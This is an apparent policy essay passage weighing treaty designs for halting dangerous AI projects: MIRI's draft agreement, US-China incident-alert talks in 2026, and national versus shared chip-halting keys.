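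The draft's quickest and most dangerous remedy would allow a single state to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, against a project it had credible evidence was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The state would normally have to try milder measures such as sanctions first, but not in an emergency. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards. If the United States or China had taken the action, that country could use the consensus rule to block any reprimand.

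The draft therefore makes it procedurally easier for one power to bomb the other's data centre than for the two to switch it off remotely. Scher and colleagues would answer that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself, and that writing down the possibility of an attack makes it a better deterrent, which is a fair account of how states behave. But a short halt should still need less agreement than the draft requires, because it is quick and reversible and would be a much safer response to an uncertain alarm than an attack on a nuclear power.

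The consensus rule works better if the dangerous system is in a third country, because the United States and China could approve a halt as soon as they agreed with each other. They could also amend the treaty without the other members' consent. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as more responsive and would let it expand.

Two other proposals aim to prevent dangerous systems from being built. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would ban AI development above a fixed amount of computation. The cap would apply without an emergency vote, but wouldn't by itself stop a smaller system that turned out to be dangerous. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* introduces a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", under which AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks, including loss of control, became unacceptable. Countries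 would still have to agree in advance how the institutes would settle disagreements about whether the risks were unacceptable.

### The United States and China in December 2026

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents. He kept export controls on chips out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

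Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the idea at a summit in Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. The governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and agreed to establish a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by or in November. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

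On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. He gave no date for opening the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

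Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the chip disputes remained unresolved.

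Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

This is far from shared authority over a halt. The two governments have agreed to have a way to warn each other. They have not publicly defined an incident that requires a warning, promised to stop a system after receiving one, or agreed to let inspectors check that it has stopped. A shared key would come after those steps, and would need a common design for chips that the United States is currently trying to keep out of China.

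The channel could still save time. In the six-hour example, the rival could use it to send evidence directly to officials in the host country, who might then order a halt themselves. Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their full agreement in stages, starting with measures to improve confidence and transparency. The September agreement resembles that first stage, although neither government has said it is working toward the full agreement they propose.

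### Why states might refuse, and what could persuade them

A government's most obvious fear is that a rival would use the halt against it in a war. Even 12 hours without AI could be decisive if its armed forces depended on it. Negotiators could exempt military chips, but a government could then run its most dangerous system on them. For monitoring, Scher and colleagues suggest a compromise in which foreign inspectors would still check sensitive sites, but less intrusively.

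Negotiators could reduce the temptation to abuse a halt by making it apply equally to both powers' chips. A country that stopped its rival's data centres would then stop its own as well. This rule suits a worldwide emergency, but it would shut down many chips unnecessarily if the danger came from one building. It also wouldn't deter a country that depended much less on AI than its rival.

A leading country may also worry that states outside the agreement would overtake it. MIRI replies that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says its draft would require members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on building superintelligence against outsiders, but not to enforce it themselves. This reply is more convincing for a long ban than for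 an emergency halt, because a dangerous system already running outside the coalition could do harm before export controls took effect.

Smaller countries complain instead that two powers would control chips everywhere. As an incentive to join, Scher and colleagues would let only members buy AI chips freely and use them under supervision. A country that needs the chips might accept, but it would have good reason to ask for a vote. Giving more countries a vote would slow decisions that need approval, but it would do less harm under presumed approval, where late replies do not prevent a halt.

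Governments might also doubt the evidence, especially if it came from a rival's spies. The MIRI draft would have the technical body pass everything it learned to both the United States and China, so that each could reach its own conclusion. That would help if the evidence was monitoring data, but a country might still refuse to reveal a secret source within six hours.

#### National keys over national chips

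The simplest way to protect national control is to give each country the key to the chips on its own territory. The international body could then ask for a halt, but only the host government's keyholders could sign one. No government could stop another country's chips in a war, and each country could follow its own laws on who decides.

Buyers would need auditors to confirm that the chipmaker had fused in only their own country's public key and had kept no other way to stop the chips. Chips that moved abroad would still accept the first country's key. For legal sales, the two-level arrangement of root and operational keys could help, because the root keyholders could certify a new national key after the move. Both countries would need to trust those keyholders.

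National keys also make a worldwide halt harder to coordinate. Suppose copies of a dangerous system are running in ten countries, and each government independently has a 90% chance of halting its chips within six hours. The chance that all ten would succeed is only about 35%. A single shared order could reach every connected chip at once.

The most serious weakness of national keys is that other countries cannot stop a host government's chips if it refuses to act. They would be left with diplomacy, sanctions or force. A country could agree to a limited exception, such as letting the international body halt its largest civilian data centres for up to 12 hours, no more than twice a year. It would keep sole control of its other chips and of any longer halt.

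A more modest step would be for two governments to each agree to halt a named group of their own chips when the other asked and did the same, and to let inspectors confirm that both groups had stopped. They would not need a shared key, and they could first test the arrangement on a few chips in each country. Either government could still break its promise in a real emergency.
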